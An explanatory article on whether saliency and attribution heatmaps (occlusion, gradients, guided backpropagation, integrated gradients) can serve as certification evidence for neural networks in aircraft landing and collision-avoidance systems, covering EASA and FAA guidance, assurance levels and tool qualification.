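# Post-hoc attribution methods as certification evidence for aviation neural networks

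## Aircraft certification and the neural networks at issue

Post-hoc attribution methods are techniques for explaining what a trained neural network did with a particular input. They score each part of the input for its contribution to one output. When the input is a camera image, engineers usually overlay the scores in colour as a heatmap or saliency map. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are among the best-known methods. These methods matter to aviation because a company that wants to fly a neural network must first persuade a regulator that the network is safe, and the established ways of doing so are poorly suited to learned software.

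Such heatmaps already exist for landing systems. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a network developed by the Swiss company Daedalean and tested in a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Nothing in the network's design or training forces it to use only the runway, so the researchers tested which parts of the image affected its position estimate. They blurred small squares of approach images one at a time and recorded how far the estimate moved. It moved most when the blur fell on the runway, especially its corners and edge lines, or on the horizon. What a certifier can learn from a heatmap that highlights the runway depends on what certification requires and on what the network computes.

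### How an aircraft system earns approval

Certification starts from hazards. Engineers list the functions of each system, work out how each function could fail, and sort the failures by the harm they would do. The worse the harm, the rarer the failure must be and the stricter the development process, which the industry grades by development assurance level (DAL). Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce the scheme in one chart. For large transport aeroplanes it comes to roughly this:

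| Failure category | Typical effect | Ceiling on probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and of life | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

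The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, and divided the resulting 10⁻⁷ equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also puts the standard in words. As the training company Sassofia (2024) restates it, such a failure is not expected during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way of complying with the rule, but applicants may propose others.

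The assurance level depends on the function and how it is used, so the same network can face very different requirements. Balduzzi and colleagues assigned level C to their landing guidance when a pilot flies with it in clear daylight, because a pilot looking out of the window will notice bad guidance and correct it. They assigned level A for an autonomous landing, where undetected bad guidance could fly the aircraft into the ground. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, found that the level also varies for a network that reads airport signs, from D as a pilot's aid to C as a monitor that can trigger the brakes and B or A for driverless taxiing.

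For software, the level determines which objectives apply from DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant should satisfy every objective that DO-178C lists for the assigned level. Much of the standard relies on tracing. For example, if the system is required to warn the crew when the aircraft descends below a given height with its landing gear up, engineers must link that requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that exercise those lines, and the test results. The links also run backwards, so an inspector can check which requirement any line of code implements. A line that traces to no requirement is extraneous and has to be explained or removed.

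### Why learned weights break the trace

The code that runs a neural network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and a single image exercises nearly all of it. What the network does with the image depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Durand and colleagues give three reasons why an engineer cannot trace the weights to requirements. First, there are often millions of them, and different subsets matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow one weight through to its effect on the output. (The landing network of Balduzzi and colleagues has about 2.25 million, and the system runs four copies with different weights.) Second, the weights come from example data, whereas the constants in a conventional navigation filter come from physics or a specification. This moves the burden of tracing from the code to the data. Third, the network's intermediate layers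 form representations of the image that do not correspond to anything in the requirements document.

Engineers can trace the data instead, as Dmitriev and colleagues did. They treated the training images as a form of requirement and tagged each file with the written condition it served, such as fog, dusk or a distance of 12 to 14 metres from the sign. An inspector can then see what the network could have learned from, but not what it learned. Engineers have no good way to answer the backward question of whether the software contains anything that no requirement called for. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which builds a safety argument for a hypothetical level A network. One of their three top-level claims was that any part of the implementation beyond the requirements has no unacceptable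 impact. Because engineers cannot always pick out parts of a network and trace them, they instead listed the ways the component could fail and called for a written requirement against each one, either on the component itself (on its training data, for instance) or on the equipment that receives its output.

Testing could hardly fill the gap at level A. To support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, an applicant would need about three billion hours of representative operation without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million labelled images, a large test set by the standards of the field, amount to 46 hours of flight at six frames a second.

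Less severe failures have looser probability targets, which take fewer tests to demonstrate, and experts disagree about whether certification at these levels also requires explaining the network's inner workings. Durand and colleagues argue that it does not, though they say explanations might help with debugging. They want the applicant to define the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated conditions of weather, light, distance and runway type in which the system is to work, and then estimate the probability of failure across it. In their notional example, a missed runway counts as a major failure with a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which about 30,000 representative approaches without a miss would support.

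In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) dispute the statistical argument. They argue that a finite test set cannot readily distinguish a network that has learned something general from one that relies on an accidental feature of the data. The weak point in the statistical argument is its assumption that the test images are representative. If they share the accidental feature with the training images, a network that relies on it could also achieve 30,000 successes.

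Designers normally build redundancy into critical systems by installing two or three independent channels, so that one failure cannot bring down the aircraft. However, networks trained on the same images may well make the same mistake at the same moment. Because of this risk, Dmitriev and colleagues trained their two networks on images from two different flight simulators.

### What the networks do

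Most of the networks in this field are used for vision-based landing, and most designs split the task into stages. In the Daedalean system, a detector takes a 12-megapixel camera image and draws a box around each runway in view. The software enlarges the chosen box to three times its size, crops the image to it and rescales the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. At least two thirds of the second network's input therefore shows the runway's surroundings. The second network returns six numbers that describe the runway's outline in the image: the two coordinates of its vanishing point, three angles and a distance to the threshold. A geometric calculation with no learned components combines these with the runway's width from a database to give the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway).

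Valentin and colleagues use a keypoint regressor for the second stage, a network that outputs the image coordinates of the runway's four corners. Balduzzi and colleagues had decided against relying on corners alone, partly because trees can hide them. Both designs output several continuous numbers, but an attribution method scores the input for one output at a time. A single landing image can therefore require several heatmaps, which may highlight different parts of the image.

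Paul and colleagues study a simpler regressor for the moments after touchdown. It takes a greyscale image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline. Visual traffic detectors, which look for other aircraft, work much like runway detectors. A network proposes bounding boxes, and a conventional tracker follows them from frame to frame.

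ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic is stored in a very large lookup table, which researchers trained small neural networks to replace. Each network takes five numbers rather than camera images: the distance to the other aircraft, the bearing to it, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score for each of five possible advisories, which are no turn and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a coarse value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Because the networks have so few inputs, each with a physical meaning, ACAS Xu has become a standard test case for mathematical proofs about neural networks. An attribution for one of these networks gives each input a score, and a reader can check the five scores against the geometry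 of the encounter.

Much of the public work on landing uses LARD, a family of image datasets. The first version drew its synthetic pictures from Google Earth, covered airports with a single runway, and included some hand-labelled footage of real landings. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended it to about 110,000 images from three providers of satellite imagery (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators. The images show approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres out, in good weather. About half the airports are in the training set and the rest are kept for testing, so that no network can score well by remembering a place.

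### A few pixels, hundreds of metres

Valentin and colleagues estimate that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. The camera settings of LARD 2.0 support this estimate. Its images are 1,024 pixels across with a 60-degree field of view, which corresponds to a focal length of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide at 6,000 metres then spans 887 × 45 / 6,000 pixels, or between six and seven. At 280 metres, the same runway spans more than 140 pixels.

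Estimating distance from an image is difficult because a small pixel error can produce a large distance error. An observer who judged distance only from the runway's apparent width, and measured it one pixel too wide, would place the aircraft about 5,200 metres from the threshold instead of 6,000. A real pose calculation uses the runway's whole outline, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Valentin and colleagues estimate that errors of more than two pixels shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the direction of flight.

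A network can respond to the right object and still misplace its edges by a dangerous margin. A heatmap whose cells are wider than the runway cannot show whether the network responded to the painted edge or to the grass beside it.

### Shortcuts, and two ways for an explanation to be good

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the task itself. Surrounding terrain is an obvious candidate. A network trained on hundreds of approaches to one airfield can infer a good deal about the aircraft's position from the apparent size of a particular hillside, and the same cue will help in every test flown there. Consistent with this, Balduzzi and colleagues found that their network's errors spread out and shifted to one side on runways absent from training, and they concluded that it had memorised some aspects of the training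 runways.

Changes in lighting can reduce accuracy in a similar way. Paul and colleagues report that, on the runway-alignment task, a network trained only on afternoon images had a mean squared error over its two outputs of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 at night. We can't tell from these errors alone whether the network depended on a daytime cue, such as a shadow, or simply couldn't handle dark images. Engineers use heatmaps to investigate such questions.

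Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of an image. Valentin and colleagues worry about style, such as colour grading, haze and the light at a given time of day. Each of LARD's sources has its own style and places its runways slightly differently on the globe, an offset that Bougacha and colleagues had to remove by calibrating each source. If any of that offset remained, a network could identify the source from its colours and adjust its corner estimates to match. This would lower its error on LARD but would not help in an aircraft. It would also be hard to detect with a heatmap, because the source's style affects the colour of the runway's pixels along with all the others.

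A network can use some cues outside the runway without relying on a shortcut. The horizon carries information about the aircraft's attitude, and human pilots use it. The approach lights beside the runway guide landings. Deciding which cues are legitimate is an engineering judgement about the task, and it has to be made before a heatmap can be used as evidence for or against a network. Even a legitimate cue can mislead. On one test flight, the Daedalean system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends.

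An explanation's faithfulness is easily confused with its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation matches what the network computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. A heatmap that highlights the runway edges is highly plausible, since a pilot would look there too, but it is faithful only if the network's answer depended on those pixels in the way the colours suggest. A heatmap that highlights a hillside looks wrong, but it may accurately show that the network has learned to rely on the hillside. The certifier needs faithfulness, but people can judge only plausibility by looking at a heatmap.

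## What regulators ask of explanations

EASA wants applicants to explain their neural networks but lets them choose how. Its guidance names saliency maps as one option but does not specify how faithful a map must be, or what a regulator should conclude when a batch of maps looks right. Much of EASA's thinking on the subject comes from a joint project with Daedalean that ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a network for detecting other aircraft as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) from both organisations, reported on the project.

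### Explaining a system or one of its outputs

At the time, EASA defined explainability as the capability to give people understandable and relevant information about how an AI application arrives at its results. Cima and colleagues pointed out that this definition is nearly circular and leaves open what counts as understandable. They classified explanations by their object, their recipient, and the time and expertise the recipient needs to follow them.

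An explanation can cover the whole system or, like a heatmap, only its output for one input. Cima and colleagues expect regulators, designers, accident investigators and pilots to use output-level explanations, and all except pilots to use system-level ones as well.

A neural network's architecture and weights are, strictly speaking, a complete explanation of its outputs, but retracing the arithmetic would not help anyone understand the network. An explanation that a person can follow has to leave things out, so simpler explanations tend to be less powerful. A heatmap leaves out almost everything, reducing millions of operations to one score per pixel or patch without showing how the network combined the patches.

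Cima and colleagues argue in their report that learning assurance, EASA's name for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model, already explains the system. Its stages form a W. In the first half, engineers collect data, train the network and evaluate it. In the second, they convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Cima and colleagues reason that a pilot can inspect the data, and a machine-learning specialist can check the statistical argument that performance on test images will carry over to new ones. They conclude that the data and the argument together explain why the system works, and add that nobody can offer as good a general explanation of complex human decisions.

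This stretches the word "explanation". The statistical argument gives a reason to expect accurate outputs, but it doesn't identify the features that produce them. It also depends on the test images being representative, an assumption that Valentin and colleagues dispute. Daedalean was preparing networks like these for the market, so it had an interest in a route to approval that doesn't require explaining the weights. Still, Cima and colleagues went beyond learning assurance and surveyed the available explanation methods to see which could fill the remaining gaps.

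### CoDANN II's survey and its warning

Some of the methods in the survey try to explain the whole network. A convolutional network scans an image with small grids of weights called filters, and engineers can draw the first layer's filters as tiny colour pictures. Deeper layers are too large to inspect this way. For example, one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 384 filters that are each 256 channels deep. Noisy first-layer filters may mean the network needed more training, but clean ones do not show that training succeeded.

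Engineers can also start from random noise and adjust it until a chosen unit in the network responds as strongly as possible. The resulting picture varies with the settings, and Cima and colleagues observe that researchers usually publish the most interpretable examples. A simpler method is to run an existing dataset through the network and collect the images that activate the unit most. Ordinary testing should already have revealed any errors found this way.

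Among methods for explaining single outputs, the survey covers pictures of a network's internal activations, simple models that imitate the network around one input (LIME is the best known), and saliency maps. Cima and colleagues think saliency maps could give a pilot extra information or uncover faulty behaviour. But they also warn that in experiments they cite, some popular saliency methods produced much the same map after researchers had scrambled the network's weights or its training labels.

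Cima and colleagues are concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An engineer who expects the network to use the runway will readily accept a heatmap that highlights the runway, and may dismiss a bright patch on a hillside as noise. They conclude that explanation methods applied blindly may contribute nothing to the case for trusting a system, and may produce undeserved confidence in it. They recommend setting precise requirements in advance, but do not draft any for heatmaps. A usable requirement would presumably have to name the legitimate regions of the image, set the share of the total score that must fall within them, and state which results would lead the applicant to reject the network.

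Cima and colleagues also propose interpreting the results as in a statistical hypothesis test. Engineers should start from the hypothesis that the network uses its data in a way that does not match the conditions it will fly in, then gather enough evidence to reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as certification normally does. But rejecting a hypothesis requires observations that would be improbable if it were true, so clean heatmaps would have to be improbable for a network that relies on a shortcut. Cima and colleagues do not estimate that probability. Estimating it would require making heatmaps of networks already known to be flawed.

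Cima and colleagues discuss a piece of machine-learning folklore in which a tank detector learned to recognise the time of day instead of tanks. They say such a dataset would break their data requirements, which call for images with and without tanks spread evenly over the hours of operation. This requirement works for time of day because an engineer would think to list it. Explanation methods would be more useful for features that nobody listed, and Cima and colleagues recommend them for this purpose, as an additional check that the engineers described the operating conditions correctly.

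### EASA's objectives for development

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. The paper is not binding, and EASA expects to refine what it calls a first set of usable objectives. In the meantime, EASA can apply the material to individual certification projects.

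The objectives labelled EXP concern explainability. The first nine cover what EASA calls "development and post-ops" explainability, meaning explanations for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expected expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe the explanations each of them needs to support development and learning assurance |
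| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole, for single outputs, or both |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate the level of confidence in the network's output |
| EXP-05 | Design it to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Design it to monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
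| EXP-07 | Design it to monitor whether confidence in the outputs stays at the specified operational level |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Provide for recording data, for uses such as safety monitoring in service and accident investigation |

For EXP-03, EASA refers applicants to CoDANN II for possible methods, including saliency maps. It calls this material "illustrative at this point in time" because it applies mainly to convolutional networks that process images. An applicant can therefore say that EASA recognises saliency maps as a candidate method, but EASA has not accepted that they satisfy any particular need, and CoDANN II also warns about confirmation bias.

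EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, because it considers explainability impractical without confidence in the model's performance. An applicant could therefore use heatmaps to supplement evidence from data and testing, but not to replace it. However, EASA concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. CoDANN II takes a stronger position, arguing that learning assurance is itself the explanation.

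Under EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to support at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting residual bias in the model, and showing the absence of unintended behaviours. These goals require very different amounts of evidence.

Strengthening the input-output link is the goal closest to what attribution methods produce, which is a connection between parts of an input and an output. EASA does not define how strong the link must be. CoDANN II uses a similar phrase for checking that the data and the trained network match the intended operation, and EASA may have meant something similar. If so, the heatmaps would have to cover a representative range of conditions.

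A single heatmap could reveal residual bias, such as a network's reliance on a hillside, provided the map is faithful. It would probably miss a bias towards the overall style of an image. In connection with detecting residual bias, EASA mentions both the trained model and the inference model, which is the version converted for the aircraft. Conversion can involve removing parts of the network or storing its weights less precisely, so a heatmap of the trained model may not be accurate for the inference model. An applicant would need to show that the conversion preserved the relevant behaviour or repeat the analysis afterwards.

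It is much harder to show that a system has no unintended behaviours, because the claim covers every input the system might meet and each heatmap covers only one. Engineers can trace lines of code back to requirements, but they cannot do this with a network's weights, even with a collection of heatmaps. At best, they can treat the heatmaps as a sample and estimate how common a certain kind of fault might be.

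EASA places its monitoring objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-07, under explainability, although they do not require any account of the network's reasoning. They call for functions that run while the system is in use. For images, Cima and colleagues suggest tracking simple properties such as brightness and contrast, each with an acceptable range. A brightness monitor could have flagged the night images on which Paul and colleagues' network, trained on afternoon images, did so badly, even if nobody knew why it failed. Brightening the dark images first would not necessarily solve the problem. Cima and colleagues note that a brightened image may contain less information than one taken in good light, and the engineers may not be tracking that difference.

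Such a monitor offers little protection against a shortcut that works within the ODD. If the network relies on a familiar hillside, its position estimate can be wrong even when the image is well lit and the reported confidence is high. To find such a fault before it causes an error, engineers need a way to examine what the network depends on.

### Explanations for pilots

Operational explainability concerns explanations for pilots, controllers and other end users while the system is in use. EASA treats it in the human-factors chapter of the concept paper, separately from the development objectives, but allows applicants to use the same methods for both.

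A certifier has months to judge whether a network will behave acceptably throughout its ODD and can ask a specialist to interpret the evidence, while a pilot on approach has seconds to decide whether to follow the guidance or take over. Cima and colleagues therefore want explanations for pilots to be simpler than those for a certification team, and they tie the design of pilot explanations to that of the cockpit interface. A plain warning that the camera image is outside the approved conditions may well be more useful to a pilot than a coloured overlay.

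A heatmap displayed in the cockpit would also need its own approval, because the program that generated it would be part of the airborne software, with its own failure conditions. A pilot misled by the heatmap could trust bad guidance, or abandon good guidance close to the ground. If only engineers in an office use the heatmap, the risk is instead that it contributes to the approval of an unsafe system.

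### Where the rules stand

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rules on Issue 02 of the concept paper. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

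The NPA differs from the concept paper mainly in legal purpose. The objectives in Issue 02 show applicants what EASA is likely to expect, while the NPA proposes specifications that could become part of the regulatory system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework covers explainability, robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. The framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and rules out systems that continue to learn in service. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability is a key element because operators must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely.

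The ban on learning in service helps anyone who wants to use heatmaps as evidence. Because the weights stay fixed after approval, the maps in the certification file remain applicable until the next approved update, when engineers would have to consider whether to make new ones.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Read literally, this would exclude every deep network discussed here, even one accompanied by a heatmap, because a heatmap does not show the processing between input and output. EASA's objectives are less demanding and require the applicant to establish who needs an explanation and for what purpose, then find a method that meets that need.

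On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the scope to level 3 systems, which can operate with the human user at a distance or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). When no user is present, nobody can receive an explanation during operation, so monitoring and the evidence gathered during development would matter more.

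In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still presented both Issue 03 and the NPA as proposals. EASA suggests questions that an authority might ask an applicant. Those under AI assurance concern how data are selected and how performance, generalisation and robustness are verified. Explanations appear under the human role, together with alerts, override and training. A short conference paper is limited evidence, but this arrangement suggests that EASA currently expects explanations to help a system's users more than they support the argument that its network is sound. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) shows the current phase of the agency's programme, including the rulemaking, running until 2027.

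The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which engineers freeze before release, from learning AI, which changes during operation. It favours introducing AI incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on industry consensus standards. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so applicants cannot work through it objective by objective, as they can with EASA's concept paper.

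The main industry standard in preparation is ARP6983, which its European publisher calls ED-324. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, has worked on the problem since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting, summarises the seventh draft. The committee starts from the difficulty that people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace it to functional needs. In response, the draft requires a controlled development process but relies mainly on performance, treating safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting performance thresholds with an acceptable level of error. This is closer to the position of Durand and colleagues, who see no need to explain the network's inner workings, than to that of Valentin and colleagues.

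The first issue will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, up to assurance level C. Daedalean's landing guidance, which assists a pilot in clear daylight, would fall within this limit, but an autonomous landing system at level A would not. The first issue also excludes human factors, which leaves explanations for pilots to later work.

SAE International and EUROCAE were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026. In its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), EUROCAE invited further comments until mid-September. In February, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) still expected publication that year. They wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that no certification process for AI-based systems in aviation was available, and that EASA sets objectives without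 specifying tools or methods for meeting them. EUROCAE plans to publish a supporting document for ED-324 in June 2027.

### Qualifying the tool that draws the heatmap

An applicant who wants verification credit for heatmaps, meaning a regulator's acceptance that they meet a verification objective, must consider the reliability of the program that draws them. Under DO-178C, a software tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 describes how to qualify such a tool. EASA reasons the same way about AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it should be qualified if people rely on those outputs unchecked in safety-related work.

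DO-178C has five levels of tool qualification, with level 1 the strictest. The required level depends on the damage a faulty tool could do. A code generator can insert an error into the flight software, so at assurance level A it needs tool level 1. A tool that can miss an error but not insert one normally needs level 5. If the applicant also uses that tool's results to justify omitting some other verification or development activity, the tool needs level 4 for software at assurance levels A and B.

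Under these rules, the qualification a heatmap generator needs depends on how the applicant uses the maps. If engineers use them only to look for bugs, and the applicant claims no certification credit for them, the generator needs no qualification. If the applicant cites the maps to satisfy an objective on residual bias, tool qualification level 5 seems to apply, because a faulty generator could conceal a bias. If the applicant also argues that clean maps justify fewer tests at dusk, the generator would need tool qualification level 4 for a level A landing system.

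Even at tool level 5, the applicant must write operational requirements for the tool and show that it meets them. This is easy enough for a coverage analyser, which reports the lines of code a test has executed. Engineers can run it on a ten-line program and compare its output with the right answer, worked out by hand.

Engineers can do only part of this for a heatmap generator. They can check that the program implements its published formula correctly, and on a very simple model, such as a weighted sum of inputs, they can calculate each input's contribution themselves. For a landing network with over two million weights, they have no reference answer for how much the network relies on each part of the image, which is why they need the heatmap.

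A surrogate model is a fast approximation that engineers use in place of a slower, more detailed simulation, for example of an aircraft structure. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants who use one to record the accuracy of the detailed model and to deal with any uncertainty that the approximation adds. Engineers can do this by running both models on the same case and measuring the difference. They can't measure the error in an attribution heatmap this way, because they have no detailed model of correct attributions to compare it with.

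Qualification could establish that the attribution generator calculates its scores correctly, but the applicant would need separate evidence that the scores reflect what the network relied on. Having an engineer look at every map would not remove the need for qualification, because the engineer can judge only whether a map is plausible.

### How many clean heatmaps would be enough?

Cima and colleagues recommend applying output-level methods to the training, validation and test data, and note that these datasets may be large enough to require sampling or automatic analysis. Simple arithmetic gives the most a sample could establish, assuming that every map is faithful and every reviewer reads it correctly.

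Suppose the network relies on something it should not in a fraction *p* of all images in the ODD. If engineers draw *n* images independently and at random, the probability that none is such a bad case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 images and a bad-case rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. After 300 clean maps, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that bad cases make up no more than about 1 per cent of images in the ODD. The upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so reducing it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean maps. A single bad case among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

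A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each map would need more than 800 hours to look at 300,000 maps. A network with six outputs could require six maps for each image, raising the total to 5,000 hours. A program could check the maps instead, perhaps by measuring how much of the attribution score falls on the runway, but engineers would first have to decide how to treat the horizon, the approach lights and other legitimate cues.

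Collecting independent cases is harder still. A camera recording six frames a second produces 300,000 images in under 14 hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a network that relies on a hillside in one frame probably relies on it in the next. The effective sample size may be closer to the number of separate approaches, or even airports, than to the number of images.

The bound also weakens if the maps miss some of the bad cases. With 300 clean maps, the upper limit on the rate of bad cases rises from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent if the method reveals half of them, and to about 10 per cent if it reveals a tenth. If a shortcut never shows up in the maps, such as a dependence on overall colour, no number of clean maps can limit its rate. Engineers cannot calculate a bound without knowing the method's detection rate.

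A low rate of cases in which the network relies on the wrong features does not translate directly into a low failure rate, because a network can rely on a hillside and still give the right position, or rely on the runway edges and misplace them. The probability targets in certification apply to failures. With 300,000 independent images for which the true position is known, engineers could measure the errors directly and automatically, without making heatmaps.

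Finding a common fault with heatmaps takes far fewer images than ruling out a rare one. If a network relies on the hillside in half of all images, and the heatmaps show this, five images chosen at random have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that reveals the fault. An accuracy test could miss the same fault if the hillside also appears in the test images.

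## How the attribution methods compute their scores

How an attribution method calculates its scores determines what its heatmap can reveal about a landing network. Every method starts from one input *x* and one number that the trained network returns for it, *f*(*x*). The methods vary the input in different ways, and they can produce different scores even for a function simple enough to work out by hand.

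### A network with two redundant cues

Consider a toy network that judges whether a runway is present from two cues, the threshold marking *m* and the runway edge *e*. Each cue runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly visible), and the network's confidence is

*f*(*m*, *e*) = min(1, *m* + *e*)

Either cue alone is enough for full confidence, so the second adds nothing. Suppose both cues are clearly visible, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the cues. Here it is (0, 0), where the output is 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a function of this kind to show that several popular methods miss inputs that matter. Real approaches have similar redundancy because the markings, edges and approach lights all show where the runway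 is.

### Occlusion

The most direct method is to cover part of the image and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the classifier recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of that breed, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball" because the dog had a ball with it. The score for a patch is the drop in output:

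score of patch *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with patch *i* covered)

The analyst chooses the size of the patch, how far it moves each time and what to fill it with. A 32-pixel square moving in 8-pixel steps across a 224-pixel image has 25 positions in each direction, so one heatmap takes 625 runs of the network. Balduzzi and colleagues used blur for their landing network. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses synthesised scenery, on the grounds that greyed-out images are unrealistic. The filling changes what the heatmap measures, since covering the threshold with a grey rectangle tests how the network handles an image with a hole in it, while replacing it with synthesised grass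 tests how it handles an airfield with no threshold there.

In the two-cue network, hiding the marking leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the marking scores 0, as does the edge. A patch large enough to cover both cues would score 1. The patch size can therefore determine whether the runway appears on the heatmap.

### Gradients and guided backpropagation

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients:

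score of pixel *i* = |∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three values for red, green and blue. The computer finds all the gradients in a single backward pass from output to input, as in training. The analyst has few choices to make apart from which output to explain. For the related task of generating an image typical of a class, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score rather than the class's probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

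At (1, 1), the two cues sum to 2, well above the point where the function flattens. A small change to either cue does not change the output, so both gradients are 0.

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, produces sharper maps by changing the backward pass. Most networks of this type contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative, which removes evidence that counted against the output. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient.

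The two-cue function shows the effect of that change. An engineer could build it as 1 − ReLU(1 − *m* − *e*), and guided backpropagation would then give both cues 0. For cues that are never negative, ReLU(*m* + *e*) − ReLU(*m* + *e* − 1) is the same function. Its true gradient at (1, 1) is 0 because the gradients of its two terms cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient and gives each cue a score of 1, so two networks with identical outputs can have quite different maps.

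### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by starting from the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it by fading the image in along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x* and accumulating the gradients on the way:

score of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ*] d*α*

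In the example, both cues grow together from 0 to 1. The output rises until both cues reach 0.5, then stays at 1. The gradient for each cue is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each cue scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The scores add up to this difference in general, so analysts can use the sum to check their arithmetic.

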